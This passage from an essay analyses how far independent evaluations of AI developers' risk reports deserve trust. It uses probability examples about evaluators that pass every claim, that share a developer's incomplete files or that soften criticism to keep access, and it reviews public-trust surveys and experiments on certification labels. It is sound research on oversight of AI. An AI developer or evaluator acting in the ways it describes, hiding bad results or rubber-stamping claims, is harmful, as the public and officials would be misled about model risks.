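The pass is still evidence for the claim, but much weaker evidence than before. It should also make the reader slightly more suspicious of the evaluator. The chance that the evaluator passes everything rises from 30% to 34%, because such an evaluator is more likely to have passed this claim.

Greater skill can't easily make up for this doubt. If an evaluator caught every false claim when it tried, but the reader thought there was a 30% chance that it passed everything, a pass would lower the chance of falsehood to about 7%. A pass from an evaluator that was certainly trying but caught only 70% of false claims would do the same. On these numbers, removing the doubt about the evaluator's independence would help the reader as much as making it catch every false claim.

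Real readers don't know any of these rates. Someone could estimate the 70% by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the evaluator finds. The 30% is harder to estimate because an evaluator that expects such a test may behave differently during it.

### What bad news reveals

An evaluator's published criticisms help a reader estimate the chance that it passes everything, which the example puts at 30%. An evaluator that is trying flags 18% of all claims in the example, so the chance that it would flag none of 20 claims is about 2%. If a reader learns that an evaluator checked 20 claims and flagged none, the estimated chance that it passes everything rises from 30% to about 96%.

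That figure depends heavily on the assumption that a fifth of the claims are false. If a very careful developer made 20 claims that were all true, even an honest evaluator would have a 36% chance of flagging none. Readers also need to know about all 20 checks. A company that can stop an evaluator from publishing can hide the bad results and make an honest evaluator look as if it approves everything.

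A single serious public criticism shows that an evaluator doesn't pass everything. METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports several times, but it could still be softening or omitting some criticism to keep its access. It has admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of a public report. An evaluator could also criticise small faults freely while going easy on the conclusions that matter most to the company.

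A record without disasters is much weaker evidence. Suppose an evaluator has passed 30 claims, and only one in ten false claims ever comes to light. If the evaluator was trying to catch false claims, there is about an 80% chance that none of the 30 would have been exposed. If it passes everything, the chance is still about 55%. A reader who initially saw a 30% chance that the evaluator passes everything should therefore lower that estimate only to about 23% after seeing no failures.

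### A second evaluator with the same data

Two passes are sometimes much better evidence than one. Suppose a second evaluator, as good as the first, runs its own tests, and we are certain that both are trying. The second evaluator catches 42 of the 60 false claims that the first one passed, and wrongly flags 38 of the 760 true ones. That leaves 18 false claims among the 740 that passed both, or about 2.4%.

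Now suppose the developer gives both evaluators the same file. The first evaluator missed 60 false claims, 50 because the file left out a bad result and ten because it misread something. The second evaluator can't catch the 50 either. Even if it catches nine of the other ten, 51 of the 773 remaining claims (6.6%) are false, so the second check lowers the risk by less than one percentage point.

Goldman makes the same point with a guru and his followers. If the followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If both are equally likely, the agreement adds no evidence, however expert the second person is. With separate tests, the second evaluator is about 3.2 times as likely to pass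 a true claim as a false one, but with the shared file, that falls to about 1.1 times.

Goldman thinks a second expert can add something even without separate evidence, by examining the first one's reasons and looking for objections the first had missed. If the first evaluator had missed all 60 false claims by misreading a complete file, a second reader who made mistakes independently could catch 42 of them, just as with separate tests. METR said that much of Anthropic's hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same documents could be very useful. It would be much less useful to someone who suspected that Anthropic had left documents out.

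Brundage and colleagues use the term "inter-rater reliability" for how consistently different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. Measuring it is a good way to find out whether a method depends too much on who applies it. But two teams can agree every time and both be wrong if the evidence is incomplete.

Evaluators can also have a source of error in common even if they share no files. They may use the same AI model to read transcripts, or have learned their methods from the same few people. Goldman considers this kind of indirect influence extremely common among people who work in the same field. A reader should ask what could have misled both evaluators before counting their agreement as a second opinion.

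### What people say about assurance

Surveys suggest that people like the idea of assurance. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Across eight measures, an average of 83% agreed at least somewhat that the measure would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The right to keep one's data out of the system was the most popular, at 86%, and assurance by an independent third party was the least popular, at 74%.

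In 17 of the countries, the researchers could compare the answers with a survey from late 2022:

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Would be more willing to trust AI with such measures in place | 72% | 80% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Are willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Are worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |

People asked for more reassurance as they became more worried, but that doesn't show that reassurance would work. They were predicting their own reaction to something that sounds sensible, and few people have a reason to say that monitoring a system's accuracy would put them off. They also didn't have to give anything up for the assurance, such as a cheaper or faster product. KPMG, one of the world's largest auditing firms, also has a commercial interest in hearing that people want assurance.

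Many people may not notice the measures when they exist. In the same survey, 83% were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 survey in Portugal that identified transparency and strong regulation as the most important sources of trust in government AI. It also describes a 2023 online experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues, which had less encouraging results. Giving people general information about ethical AI had little effect on their trust or their support for the policy. Their existing views on privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better.

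### A label and a mathematical guarantee

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues found a clearer effect in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), a survey of 302 Swiss adults matched to the population by age and gender. Each person picked a low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and a high-stakes one, such as diagnosing an illness or screening job applicants, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then saw the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate based on 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if each had earned it.

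With a label, average trust rose by 9.1 points in the high-stakes cases, from 49.4 to 58.5, and by 6.6 points in the low-stakes ones, from 66.7. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 points in the high-stakes cases and 4.6 in the low-stakes ones. People still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

Everyone in the survey saw the label, so there was no comparison group that rated the systems twice without it. The label was the only thing that changed between the two ratings, so participants could easily guess that the researchers expected the second rating to be higher. The true effect may well be smaller, particularly when people see a label in passing on a busy website.

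The result also doesn't show that people understood the label. In separate interviews with 12 people, only two interpreted "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, as its designers intended. Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. The label lasts three years, with two further audits in that time, but a company may replace its AI model several times before the label expires.

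Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by showing different people different levels of assurance. They asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much to hand to an adviser. One group had an AI adviser with no assurance. A second had an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a German organisation well known for inspecting cars. A third had one that had supposedly been mathematically proved to work correctly. The fourth had a certified human adviser.

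| Adviser | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences in trust between the three AI advisers were not statistically significant and, if anything, ran opposite to what the researchers had predicted. Investments rose with the level of assurance, as predicted, but those differences were not significant either. The higher median for the verified adviser could easily be due to chance.

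People thought they understood the AI adviser better with a proof than with no assurance. Their average scores were 3.30 and 2.95 out of 5, a significant difference. But they could learn from the proof only that somebody had checked the adviser, and very little about how it worked. If this effect is real, assurance might make people feel that they understand an AI system better when they don't.

The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because they were run in different countries with different products and scales. People may also respond to a label when they can compare a system with and without it, but overlook it when they see only one version. Earlier research is mixed too. Tausch and colleagues cite some studies in which seals raised trust in online shops and others, including a 2024 study of AI certification labels, that found no effect.

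Neither experiment measured real behaviour. Investing imaginary money is closer to a decision than rating trust, but participants lose nothing if they are wrong. Trust ratings explained only about 24% of the variation in how much people invested, so even when the money is imaginary, researchers can't use a higher rating as a proxy for what people would do.

### Whether the trust is better placed

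Even a large effect on behaviour would not be enough for O'Neill, because a label that made people trust every system more would mislead them about the bad ones. In the earlier example, suppose the public believes every claim that passes and rejects every claim that the evaluator flags. With an evaluator that passed everything, people would believe all 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. With the evaluator that tried to catch false claims, they would believe only 820, 60 of them wrongly, and would reject 40 true ones. They would trust fewer claims but make 100 errors instead of 200.

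To find out whether assurance helps people tell a safe system from a dangerous one, researchers would have to show them both trustworthy and untrustworthy labels. Scharowski and colleagues used one label and presented it as genuine. Tausch and colleagues gave people no reason to doubt the certificate or the proof. Their results therefore can't show whether assurance helps in this way.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) has a design better suited to that question. Participants tried to detect lies in transcripts, with advice from an AI and money at stake. The researchers told some of them how accurate the AI had been, for example that it was right in only one case out of five, and recorded whether people changed their guesses. A similar experiment on AI safety could pay people for correct decisions about which models to use, and give them reports from evaluators of varying quality.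 If the reports worked, people would follow the good evaluators more often than the bad ones.

None of these experiments asked people to judge the kind of claim found in a developer's risk report. Unlike choosing music or an investment adviser, judging whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon is unfamiliar and has no consequences for the person judging, and most people will never see the result. The readers who matter most may be officials and journalists, who could react quite differently from survey participants.

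### After a flaw or a mistake

A company that publishes its model's flaws might reasonably fear losing customers. The Melbourne and KPMG figures are consistent with that fear, because trust in AI fell while its use grew. The researchers think people probably learned more about what AI tools get wrong as they used them. But comparing two years can't show whether that lowered trust, or whether news coverage, worries about jobs or some other change did. The comparison also concerns flaws that people met or heard about, rather than those a company or evaluator chose to disclose.

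If disclosure does lower trust, the loss may be justified. A customer who stops using a model for medical questions after learning that it often invents references has made a better decision. But companies may notice only that trust has fallen. An executive whose bonus depended on public trust would have reason to prefer an evaluator that found nothing.

Tausch and colleagues also told half of their participants that the adviser had earned 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. They expected a loss to damage trust more if the adviser was certified or verified, because people would feel that someone had broken a promise. The outcome changed people's trust substantially, but the level of assurance had almost no effect overall, except on how well people thought they understood the adviser.

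This test did not show how people react when an assurance proves false. A mathematical proof that an adviser follows a client's wishes can be correct even if the market falls, and TÜV had certified the adviser's processes, not its returns. To test a false assurance, researchers would have to tell people that TÜV had made a mistake or that the proof contained an error. They could also vary who announced the error, since people might more readily forgive an evaluator that found its own mistake than one whose mistake was caught by a newspaper.

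People may also blame an evaluator for breaking a promise it never made. Tausch and colleagues describe research from the early days of online shopping, which found that shoppers took the WebTrust seal as a sign that a shop's products were good. The seal covered only the shop's business practices and security. An AI evaluator faces the same risk if it checks one section of a risk report and the public hears only that outside experts have examined the model. If the model later fails in a way the evaluator didn't examine, people may lose trust in the evaluator's check even though it was correct.
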